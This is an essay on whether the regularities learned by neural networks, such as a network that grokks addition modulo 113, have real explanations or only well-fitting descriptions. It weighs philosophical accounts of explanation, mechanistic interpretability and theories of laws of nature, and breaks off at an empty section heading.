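# Whether the regularities learned by neural networks can be explained or only fitted

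## What it means to explain a learned regularity

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the network's layout and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the final weights or write rules that match inputs to outputs. Trained networks nevertheless behave in regular ways. One tells photographs of cats from other photographs, another forecasts the weather, and another adds numbers. A learned regularity is a stable pattern in what a trained network does or computes. Because training produces these patterns, nobody can look up the reasons for them in the source code. It is an open question whether such regularities have explanations, meaning answers to why they hold, or whether the most anyone can offer is a description that predicts them well.

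### From weights to behaviour

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the incoming numbers, adds a constant to each, and applies a simple function to each result. In symbols, a layer turns the list x into σ(Wx + b), where W holds the layer's weights, b holds its constants, and σ is the simple function. The most common σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a cat detector that receives a 28 × 28 pixel image as a list of 784 numbers and outputs probabilities for "cat" and "not a cat".

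Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs a set of examples with known correct outputs, the training data, through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient descent. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the list of slopes. The program repeats this step, often many thousands of times. It contains no rules for recognizing, say, a cat. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, say that the creators of an older, rule-based program fully determine its predictions, while the creators of a learning program specify only how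 it learns to make them.

A low loss on the training data could mean that the network has merely stored the examples. Researchers therefore keep some examples back as test data, to check whether the trained network generalises, meaning that it behaves correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Freeborn recounts experiments from 2017 showing that networks with millions of weights can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, although such labels contain no pattern to find, and that the same kind of network generalises well when the labels are real.

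Test data usually resemble the training data, so a good test score tells us little about how a network will handle other kinds of input. Distribution shift is a change in the kind of inputs a network receives after training. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan (2022) discusses a network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Its makers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Freeborn takes a simpler example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a three-layer network to return whatever number it received, using only some even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

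Marcus's network illustrates the difference between fit and explanation. Fit is how closely a description matches the behaviour already observed. For anyone who had tried only even numbers near the training examples, "this network returns its input" would have fitted very well, but it would have been wrong about the next odd number. An explanation has to give the reason for the outputs, not just restate or predict them. For this network, it would have to account for both the success on even numbers and the failure on odd ones.

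### What one may want explained

Beisbart and Räz roughly define interpretability as the degree to which people understand machine-learning algorithms. An engineer can print out every weight in a neural network, but Beisbart and Räz argue that the interactions among so many units are too complex for scientists to match the network's internal activity with features that people recognise in the data.

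People who ask for an explanation can want different things. Suppose a hospital network reads a patient's records and predicts diabetes. One person may want to know why the patient is at risk, which is a question about the world that the network might help answer. Another may want to know why the network made that prediction, which is a question about its internal workings. A third may ask why training on those records produced a network that works that way. Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others, and people arguing about whether networks are "explainable" often switch between them.

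Sullivan argues that what scientists can understand about the world with a network's help is limited mainly by link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the network's complexity or opacity. She compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque. The melanoma network can help doctors understand skin lesions because medicine already knows a lot about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of over 700,000 people to predict many diseases, helps less, since it seems partly to track doctors' decisions to order tests. A network that guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs supports no conclusion about the origins of orientation, because it picks up grooming and photographic conventions, and much of the other evidence speaks against the theory its makers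 hoped to support. Because Sullivan's comparison holds opacity constant, however, it cannot show how much opacity limits understanding. Räz and Beisbart (2022) objected in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that poor understanding of networks does limit what scientists can understand with them. Beisbart developed the objection in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), arguing that even when there is strong evidence that a network tracks the correlations in its subject, opacity can prevent anyone from telling whether it contains a law, a cause, a mechanism or anything else that would make its prediction an explanation. He grants that scientists can pick out factors that matter by running a network on many altered inputs, provided they already know a good deal about the subject. If Beisbart is right, even answering the question about the patient depends on understanding what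 is going on inside the network.

Whether learned regularities can be explained is a question about networks and their training, not about the subject matter of their data, such as moles or diabetes. Part of such an explanation is an account of the internal workings behind a network's behaviour. Some methods, such as saliency maps, do not attempt this. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most affected the output. It can reveal that a classifier meant to tell dogs from wolves has relied on snow in the background, which is useful to know, but it does not show how the network gets from snow to "wolf". Mechanistic interpretability tries to show this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the field as a set of techniques for explaining behaviour succinctly by reference to internal representations and computations. It adds that practitioners disagree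 about what to treat as the mechanism, such as single units or patterns spread over many units. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as reverse engineering, generally by finding circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a given behaviour.

The other part of the question is why training produced those workings. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of the training process is emerging. This theory mostly describes coarse statistics and makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute. The paper proposes calling it "learning mechanics" and compares it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The comparison implies that each field can explain things the other cannot. A complete diagram of a circuit need not show why training built that circuit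 when others would have matched the examples equally well, and a theory that predicts how fast the loss falls may not describe the steps by which a particular network adds two numbers.

Freeborn uses the history of astronomy to describe degrees of understanding. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of Mars's positions and could predict others by interpolating between them. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but could not explain why the orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. Kepler's ellipse explains the positions even without Newton's law, and a circuit might likewise explain a network's outputs even if no one knows how the circuit arose. Much of the dispute is about whether circuits are like Kepler's ellipse or closer to a better way of interpolating between Brahe's records.

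### Addition modulo 113

A network trained to add two numbers modulo 113 is small enough to check completely. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and a sum that reaches 113 starts again from zero. For example, 110 + 5 gives 2, the remainder when 115 is divided by 113. Each input can take 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, each with one correct answer.

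In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, each number enters the network as a separate symbol, and nothing in the encoding indicates that 5 is next to 6 or that 110 is larger than either. Any order the numbers have inside the network must have come from training. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer.

A network could get every pair right in two very different ways. It could contain a lookup table, which stores one answer for each of the 12,769 pairs and contains no general rule. The entry for "110, 5" is "2", the entry for "110, 6" is "3", and so on. Or it could contain a general procedure that computes the remainder for any pair. Both give the same answer on every input, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs could predict the network without error and still not know which one it contains.

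The size of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained is no obvious reason to rule out a table either. The network has one block with 512 units, each connected to 128 incoming and 128 outgoing numbers. That block alone therefore has 131,072 weights, about ten for every possible pair.

Holding pairs back for testing works better. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the pairs, roughly 3,830, and tested it on the remaining 8,900 or so. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, whereas a table of the training answers would have kept failing on them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Freeborn found the same pattern in a similar network trained on 60% of the pairs. He points out that a memorised solution has no reason to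 succeed on withheld pairs, since they are not close to the training pairs in any straightforward sense.

This is strong evidence, but it depends on knowing which pairs the network saw in training as well as on the outputs. If someone copied all 12,769 outputs of the finished network into a table, a person who didn't know the history of either could not tell the network from the table by testing inputs. Examining their internal workings might reveal the difference. Erasing one line of the table makes one answer wrong, whereas damaging a step in a general procedure should spoil the answers for many pairs at once.

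Success on withheld pairs also does not identify the procedure. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, whereas the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed turn the numbers into rotations around a circle. A network might also combine a rule for most pairs with stored answers for a few, and Freeborn notes that pockets of memorisation coexist with broad generalisation in larger networks. Each possibility gives a different explanation of why 110 and 5 give 2, and all are compatible with perfect prediction.

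Neural networks literally fit curves. Freeborn explains that, with the common choice of activation function σ, the function a network computes consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, and training adjusts the pieces until they pass close to the data. This describes how the network relates to its data, but leaves open how a human account of the network relates to the network. A fitted curve may well have a reason for its shape. One view is that learned regularities have explanations, and that research on the insides of networks and on their training can find them. The opposing view is that there is only fit, and that what people call explanations of a network are descriptions that predict its behaviour more or less well.

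## Accounts of explanation applied to a trained network

Philosophers of science have debated what an explanation is since the 1940s. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) reports that no theory has won general agreement. Philosophers commonly start from the idea that a scientific explanation answers a why-question, but they disagree about what the answer must contain. The disagreement is easiest to see in a small case, such as why the network trained on addition modulo 113 outputs 2 when given 110 and 5.

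Dividing 110 + 5 by 113 leaves a remainder of 2. This explains why 2 is the correct answer, but not why the network gives it. Early in training, the same network got most of the withheld pairs wrong, even though the arithmetic was the same.

### Laws and probabilities

The modern debate began with a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. On their deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the deduction must fail without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing Mars's future position from Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the Sun. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows that the laws and circumstances gave us reason to expect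 the event. Not every true generalisation is a law. In Hempel's example, it may be true that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, but that doesn't explain why any particular member is bald.

For the network, the premises would be its weights, the rule for computing each layer, and the input "110, 5". From these one can deduce that 2 gets the highest score. The deduction is valid and the premises are true, but it is doubtful whether any of them is a law. Counting the highest score as the answer is a convention, and "this network returns the remainder" describes a single object, much as Hempel's remark describes a single school board. Philosophers separately dispute what makes a generalisation a law.

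The classic counterexample to the account is a flagpole. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. The height of the pole, the position of the Sun and the law that light travels in straight lines entail the length of the shadow, and seem to explain it. The length of the shadow, the position of the Sun and the same law also entail the height of the pole, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with the network. If it answers every pair correctly, one can deduce from the answer 2 and the second input 5 that the first input was 110, since no other number from 0 to 112 fits, but the answer does not explain why someone entered 110.

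An argument can also meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions while relying on an irrelevant premise. Suppose someone casts a spell over a spoonful of salt and drops it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water and this salt is hexed, so it follows that the salt dissolves, but the spell had nothing to do with its dissolving. Similarly, one could deduce the answer 2 from the true premise that every copy of this network that runs on a Tuesday answers 2 to 110 and 5.

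Hempel added an inductive-statistical account for events that laws make only probable. On this account, if most people who take penicillin recover from a streptococcus infection, that high probability explains why Jones recovered after taking it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use the account to explain a network's accuracy by citing its training procedure and training data. A similar argument would cover 110 + 5. Networks that have trained for long enough on this task answer nearly every pair correctly, and this network has trained for long enough, so it very probably answers 2. This argument gives us a reason to expect the answer but doesn't explain how the network reaches it. The account also fails for rare outcomes. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of brain damage, and most of them never do, yet the syphilis seems to explain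 the paresis when it occurs. Likewise, if a network gets one pair in a thousand wrong, its general reliability can't explain the error, and errors are often what people most want to understand.

Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance account of 1971 drops the demand for high probability and requires only that a factor change the probability of the outcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this condition as P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y), meaning that the probability of Y given X differs from the probability of Y overall. Syphilis meets the condition because it raises the probability of paresis from zero, and the spell over the salt does not. But the condition is too easy to meet, because so many things correlate without either causing the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of ice cream sales, which are higher on days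 with more shark attacks, perhaps because hot weather increases both.

Correlations inside a network can mislead in the same way. A network that gets every pair right gives the answer 2 for 113 of the 12,769 pairs, just under 1%. Suppose the answer is 2 in 20% of the cases where a certain unit is active. The unit is then statistically relevant to the answer 2, but the later parts of the network might not use it. If they don't, its activity is correlated with the answer without helping to cause it, as with shark attacks and ice cream.

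### Causes and mechanisms

On Salmon's causal-mechanical account of 1984, an explanation shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. It cites causal processes, which carry a mark or their own structure continuously through space and time, and causal interactions, in which processes meet and change one another. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets another whose peaks and troughs are reversed.

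Erasmus and colleagues apply Salmon's account to networks by treating each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. Taken literally, the account fits networks only loosely, because a computer may store a layer's output in memory and fetch it later, so what moves continuously through space is electric current, not the numbers in the description of the network. The account also has trouble distinguishing what is relevant to an explanation from what isn't. When a chalked cue strikes a white ball and the white ball strikes a red one, both momentum and a little blue chalk may pass along the chain, but only the momentum explains why the red ball moves. Similarly, in the addition network, a signal that raises all 113 scores by the same amount travels to the output like any other, but it can't affect which score is highest.

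On James Woodward's interventionist account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental change to C that could affect E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) lists what an explanation then requires: a true causal generalisation, the actual starting conditions, a derivation of the outcome from both, and information about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Woodward calls the last part answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the charge and shape of a long straight wire can explain the strength of the electric field around it, since the same reasoning shows what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is irrelevant because repainting the wire would not change the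 field.

This account gives the right answer for the earlier counterexamples. Lengthening the flagpole lengthens the shadow, but changing the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole's length. Salmon described a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not become pregnant without them either. To test whether the suspicious unit affects the answer 2, a researcher can set its activity to zero and see whether the answer changes. Few sciences allow such clean experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, with arbitrary precision, and repeat the experiment perfectly.

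Causal generalisations also differ in how widely they hold. Hooke's law, which relates the force in a spring to how far it stretches, fails when the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, "this network returns its input" held only over a narrow range for the network that Gary Marcus trained on even numbers. By contrast, "replacing the second number with the next one moves the answer one step forward, from 112 round to 0" could hold for every pair that the addition network accepts. This causal generalisation about inputs and outputs can be used to answer some what-if questions, but it would be equally true of a lookup table.

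Woodward's account is about causal explanation, but some explanations do not seem causal. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children because 23 is not divisible by three, and no intervention could make it divisible. Woodward need not deny that such explanations exist. Answering the question about the network probably requires both kinds. If the network represents 110 and 5 as rotations through 110/113 and 5/113 of a full turn, then mathematics explains why the combined rotation ends up in the same place as 2/113 of a turn, but only facts about causes can explain why the network combines rotations at all.

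New mechanist philosophers such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver hold that an explanation should show how causes work together. A mechanism consists of entities and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce the phenomenon. In protein synthesis, for instance, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include their binding to each other and the steps that end in the release of a finished protein. A drug trial may show that a drug causes recovery without revealing its mechanism. In the addition network, the entities could be units, and the activities could be summing and sending numbers. At a higher level, the entities could be larger parts that turn each input into a rotation, combine the rotations and convert the result into scores.

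Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver regards Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's original model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecular machinery that opens them. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. For example, magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, where one phase gives way to another, although they are made of very different materials. Physicists explain this similarity by showing that most of the material details are irrelevant to it. If networks trained to add all behaved alike despite having very different weights, a complete description of one network's parts might not explain their shared behavior.

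### Explanations and their audiences

Unlike the accounts so far, the one Bas van Fraassen gave in 1980 makes explanation depend on who is asking, because the same words can express different questions. Someone who asks why a network answers 2 may want to know what separates the scores for 2 and 3, or what training changed if the network gave a different answer early on. Räz recommends considering contrasts between models and between sets of training data as well as between inputs, but he denies that every request for an explanation involves a contrast. He thinks that when a model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with a few variables, one can fully answer a question that specifies no contrast.

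An explanation can depend on a contrast without being subjective. Once the questioner has said "rather than 3", facts about the network answer the question. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, therefore call a pragmatic theory "thorough-going" only if context still plays a role after it has been spelled out. Van Fraassen's view also lets context determine what kind of answer is relevant. In his example, a man built a tower to exactly the height at which its shadow would fall on a particular spot, so the shadow seems to explain the height. One can reply that the man's wish, not the shadow, explains the height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected more broadly that without some limit on what counts as relevant, almost anything could explain anything.

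Henk de Regt ties scientific understanding, rather than explanation itself, to what people can do. In his view, people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who thinks of the network as combining rotations can see that swapping 110 and 5 should leave the answer unchanged, while someone who has only the weights would have to redo the arithmetic. But a person who had never learned modular arithmetic might not be able to see this from the rotations either, so intelligibility depends on the person as well as the theory.

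### The argument that complexity cannot defeat an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues think people confuse explanation with understanding when they say, as they often do, that networks become less explainable as they become more complex and accurate.

1. An explanation has three parts: the phenomenon in question, the material that accounts for it, and a relation between the two.
2. Each of four standard accounts specifies that relation. For Hempel and Oppenheim it is deduction from laws, and for Hempel's statistical account it is inductive support. Salmon requires causal processes and interactions that lead to the phenomenon, and the new mechanists require entities and activities that produce it.
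3. Where the relation holds there is an explanation, even if nobody finds it satisfying.
4. Adding correct detail does not destroy the relation. If an event follows from a law L, it also follows from a hundred more specific laws that together entail L. A mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism.
5. All four accounts apply to neural networks.

They conclude that a network has explanations no matter how complex it is. They support the claim that the accounts apply with the example of an 18-layer network that rates breast density in mammograms. Its makers trained it on 41,479 images, and in testing it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories. A deductive explanation of one of its ratings would list every weight and connection, the input values, and the "law" that an image goes into the most probable category.

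On this view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand. The remedy is what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation, which means turning the explanation into one that people can understand more easily. For example, one might restrict it to a single patient's image, or replace the network with a simpler formula that gives similar outputs.

The claim that added detail is harmless is convincing for deduction, since a valid argument stays valid with more premises. It is weaker for statistical explanation. Suppose we learn that Jones's infection was resistant to penicillin. His recovery was then improbable, and on Hempel's account the penicillin no longer explains it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the inductive relation remains and the explanation is merely less successful. But they also say that a gene linked to breast cancer could not explain a patient's disease if it made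 the disease less probable. An added fact can therefore remove a statistical explanation, although this matters little for a single output of a deterministic network.

They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way that the spell over the salt is, but some of it is irrelevant, at least to any one output. When a unit's incoming sum is negative for 110 + 5, the unit outputs zero, and its 128 outgoing weights all multiply zero. Changing those weights to any other numbers would not affect the answer. A list of all the network's weights would therefore include some that are as irrelevant to that answer as the spell is to the salt's dissolving.

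The claim most open to dispute is that an explanation need not satisfy anyone. Erasmus and colleagues defend it by pointing out that, on most current theories, understanding requires an explanation plus something else that depends on the person, so someone can have an explanation and still not understand. This is correct, but it only removes one bad argument for the pragmatic view, which holds that an explanation must suit its audience. A philosopher could still defend that view on other grounds. The choice of accounts also matters, because Erasmus and colleagues leave out Woodward's, which handles relevance better than the deductive and causal-mechanical accounts they rely on. They omit it partly because he asks for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying".

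### A list of every weight

Anyone can trace how the addition network adds 110 and 5 by writing down every weight, starting with the numbers that stand for 110 and 5, and carrying out each multiplication and addition in order to compute the 113 scores. The score for 2 is the highest, so the network answers 2. The block of 512 units alone takes over a hundred thousand multiplications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation". They note that every network has one for every input, and that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They also say that it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

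The record of the arithmetic does explain something about the answer 2, because it shows that the weights and the input produced it. If a faulty chip had produced the 2 by accident, the arithmetic would have given a different result. The record explains much less about the regularity. Suppose that 110 and 5 were among the training pairs. The network would then have answered 2 both early in training, when it failed on most withheld pairs, and at the end, when it succeeded on nearly all of them. The two records would have the same form and length. Both would be correct, but neither would include the fact that the network had learned to add in between.

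The list does answer the what-if questions that Woodward expects an explanation to answer. If the 5 were a 6, or any weight were different, the same arithmetic would give the new result. But the list answers these questions one at a time, and each answer takes a full recalculation. It also mixes weights that affect the result with weights that don't, such as the 128 attached to an inactive unit. A causal explanation should leave these out, just as it leaves out the colour of the wire. Removing them would make the list shorter and more relevant, but it could still run to tens of thousands of numbers.

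David Marr's three levels of analysis, from his 1982 book on vision, suggest that people who ask for an explanation usually want something other than the list of weights and multiplications. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. At the computational level, the addition network returns the remainder of the sum, so a sum of 115 gives 2. At the algorithmic level, one account is that it turns the inputs into rotations and combines them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the list at the implementation level, where they say we already know essentially everything. We still lack the algorithm, which is where a table and a rotation procedure differ.

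Erasmus and colleagues can accept all of this. They allow that higher-level mechanistic explanations may exist and be easier to follow, but hold that the lower-level one is still an explanation. Marr's levels do not refute their view, because the lower-level explanation still answers a question, even if it is not the one people wanted answered.

Michael Strevens gives a more direct reason to reject the full list. On his account, one starts with premises that describe all the causal influences on an event and together entail that it occurred, then removes or weakens every premise as far as the entailment allows. The remaining factors are the difference-makers, and only they explain the event. If a rock breaks a window, its exact path affects the pattern of the cracks, but a slightly different path would also have broken the window, so the exact path isn't part of the explanation of why it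 broke. Applied to the network, the procedure first discards the idle weights, then replaces precise values with ranges, as long as 2 still gets the highest score. If rounding a weight to two decimal places leaves the answer unchanged, the remaining decimals aren't part of the explanation.

This weakening needs a limit, or it ends in the empty statement that the weights are such that 2 wins, which is true of lookup tables and rotation procedures alike. Strevens blocks similar cases by requiring cohesion: the causal processes an explanation covers must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. A rock or a sonic boom can break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom" is not a single explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation reports complaints that judgements of cohesion are vague. Physics also seems to be the wrong measure for software, since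 the same network can run on very different chips, and a table and a rotation procedure can run on one chip using the same kinds of electrical events. Strevens allows scientists to set implementation details aside as a presupposed "framework", which would help with the differences between chips, but they would still have to say which differences between sets of weights amount to a difference in procedure.

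A defender of Erasmus and colleagues could say that the list of weights is already an explanation, and that Strevens and Marr merely describe better ones, which interpretation can produce from the list. Part of the dispute is then about the word "explanation". But in Erasmus and colleagues' sense of the word, a network that has memorised random labels is just as explainable as a network that adds, because it also has a complete list of weights for every output. If every possible network is explainable in this sense, calling a network explainable doesn't show whether it contains a general procedure.

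### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter definition, but only for mechanistic interpretability. They count an explanation as part of that field if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They say that explanations outside the field can still be valuable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the larger software system around it. This excludes explaining a chatbot's answer by its prompt, the tools it used, or the reasoning it wrote out before answering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count the rule for turning a network's scores into a single output as part of the system. For the addition network, a model-level explanation therefore accounts for why 2 receives the highest score, but not for how the surrounding program then selects 2 as the output.

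An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone who says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. The condition excludes convenient fictions, however well they predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a 2023 account of grokking fails it, because the account relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits. For the rotations in the addition network to meet the condition, they would have to be more than a convenient way of describing its numbers. Philosophers also use "ontic" in a stronger sense, in which explanations are things in the world and not descriptions. Erasmus and colleagues reject this sense, although it would make their conclusion easy to reach. Every network would then have an explanation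 simply by existing, which is not what people want when they ask for one.

A causal-mechanistic explanation describes a process from beginning to end without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" is true but describes no process. The condition also rules out statistical associations, explanations by purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) and explanations that cite only a law. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" is therefore excluded, but an explanation that the rod's atoms vibrated more strongly and moved further apart is allowed. For a network trained to add, the condition excludes "it answers 2 because its job is to add" and "it answers 2 because networks of this kind generalise after enough training". It also excludes much of the emerging theory of training, to the extent that the theory consists of general laws about loss and data.

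Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define "falsifiable". In Karl Popper's usage, a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it. "Setting this unit to zero will change the answer to 110 + 5" is falsifiable because one experiment could prove it wrong, while "This unit has something to do with numbers" hardly qualifies because almost any result would fit it.

The full list of weights meets all four conditions. It concerns the network alone, refers to numbers the network contains, follows every step from input to scores, and could be proved wrong by a single recalculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend the conditions to test only whether an explanation is mechanistic. They think a good explanation should also be compact and useful, and should describe the network in terms of the features it learned during training. They leave to later work a full account of what makes one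 mechanistic explanation better than another.

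## Regularities that no designer fixed

When a pocket calculator rounds 2.5 up to 3, it does so because somebody wrote an instruction to that effect, and a patient person could find the instruction. Nobody wrote an instruction that makes a trained network turn 110 and 5 into 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people grow neural networks instead of building them. This difference suggests an argument that learned regularities have no explanations:

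1. To explain a rule-governed system is to recover the rules that someone or something laid down for it.
2. Nobody and nothing laid down rules for a trained network.
3. Therefore there are no rules to recover, and the regularities people find in a network are only patterns that fit its behaviour.

The first premise seems right for calculators that work as intended. But suppose the programmer meant the calculator to round halves up and typed the wrong symbol, so that it turns 2.5 into 2. The instruction she typed by accident explains the 2, and the rule she had in mind doesn't. So if "laid down" means "intended", the premise is false even for some machines that have designers. If it only means "put in place inside the machine", the second premise is doubtful, because training puts weights in place inside a network.

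A similar ambiguity arises about nature. Physicists use laws to explain the orbits of planets, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone or anything established those laws.

### Laws from a lawgiver

Early modern scientists would have accepted something close to the first premise. According to *Laws of God or Laws of Nature?*, the idea of unchanging mathematical laws of nature became prominent in the seventeenth century along with a theological view of them. René Descartes thought the laws were divine commands, which never change because God never changes.

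John Foster (2004), in *The Divine Lawmaker*, gives a modern argument for a lawgiver. He begins with induction, the practice of predicting future cases from past ones. Dropped stones have always fallen, so we expect the next one to fall. According to Graham Oppy's review, Foster thinks such a regular record is too improbable to be chance. The best explanation is a law that makes stones fall, and from the law we can deduce that the next stone will fall too. But Foster finds such laws puzzling, because they make events necessary although the laws themselves might not have held. He considers impersonal sources for the regularities and rejects each one. Lower-level regularities would leave the overall regularity of the world unexplained. If each object just had its own dispositions, we still wouldn't know why objects of the same type have the same ones. Foster concludes that the God of Judaism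 and Christianity imposes the regularities.

Foster's argument and the no-designer argument share the premise that a regularity has a satisfactory explanation only if something imposed it. Foster holds that the regularities of nature must have such an explanation, and concludes that someone imposed them. The no-designer argument goes in the opposite direction, from the premise that nobody imposed a network's regularities to the conclusion that they have no satisfactory explanation.

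Oppy's main objection to Foster is therefore also relevant to networks. Foster's God is free and could have made a universe with other regularities, and nothing explains why he wanted these. Oppy says that Foster asks people to exchange unexplained regularities for unexplainable desires. If an explanation can end in a choice that nothing explains, it is hard to see why it couldn't end in a physical fact or a set of weights that nothing explains. Oppy also points out that Foster reaches God by eliminating the alternatives, and thinks Foster dismisses some too quickly, including the view that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise. The review of *The Divine Lawmaker* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise finds that Foster lacks the premise that laws are "contingently necessary".

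Richard Swinburne also argues from natural regularities to God, but his account of explanation does not support the first premise. *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (Swinburne 2010) distinguishes personal explanation from inanimate explanation. An example of the first is that his hand moves because he has the power to move it, wants to get someone's attention, and believes that moving it will do that. An example of the second is that a piece of iron expands because it has the power to expand and is liable to exercise that power when heated. He says the law that all iron expands when heated is, strictly speaking, not part of this explanation, because it only describes the powers of all pieces of iron. One can therefore explain why the iron expanded without mentioning God.

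Swinburne argues that God explains why there is a universe with simple regularities at all. His argument depends on treating simplicity as evidence of truth. If we find three pages of one philosophical argument in a library, all in similar handwriting, it is more probable that one person wrote them than that three people with similar handwriting independently had the same thought and a different page from each survived. He thinks a single God is likewise the simplest explanation of the universe. *The Argument from Laws of Nature Reassessed* adds that simple laws would be very unlikely in advance, but that a God who wanted free agents to be able to carry out their plans would have had a reason to choose them. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, objects that Swinburne's general account of simplicity relies on a deeply problematic notion of what it is to postulate a property.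 But even if Swinburne is right about God, the no-designer argument needs the much stronger claim that nothing has an explanation until we trace it to a lawgiver.

Nancy Cartwright's *No God, No Laws* supports the argument's claim that laws need a lawgiver. Cartwright holds that laws of nature are essentially responsible for what happens, and she argues that no such laws can exist without God. But she does not conclude that science explains nothing. In her view, events happen because natural systems exercise their powers, such as the power of a mass to attract other masses. What physicists call laws describe these powers, which can serve in place of laws without any appeal to God. So someone can believe that every law needs a lawgiver and still reject the first premise, by denying that explanations need laws.

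### Laws that govern

Many philosophers think that laws govern the world although nobody made them. Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley each proposed a version of this view in 1977, and David Armstrong developed his own in a 1983 book. Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, notes that the three arrived at it independently. All three hold that a law is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. Philosophers often write the relation as N(F, G), meaning that being F necessitates being G. If being heated iron necessitates expanding, then every piece of heated iron expands. The reverse does not follow, since all members of the Greensbury School Board may be bald without membership necessitating baldness. The view thus offers a simple way to distinguish laws from accidents and to explain why a lawful regularity holds.

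Cartwright doubts that relations between abstract things could make anything happen. Even if force, mass and acceleration must be related as the textbook says, we would still need to explain why this relation makes actual objects move accordingly, and she thinks no such explanation is possible. Armstrong tried to make universals less abstract by holding that they exist only in the things that have them. Swinburne replies that this can't explain why the first piece of iron ever heated expanded, since until then the relation had no instance to exist in. According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), others who think that laws govern, such as Tim Maudlin, do not reduce laws to anything else.

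If laws govern, the first premise is partly right, because there are rules to recover and recovering them explains the regularities. But nobody had to write those rules. So the no-designer argument would have to show that nothing in a network governs its outputs, not only that nobody designed it.

### Laws as the best summary

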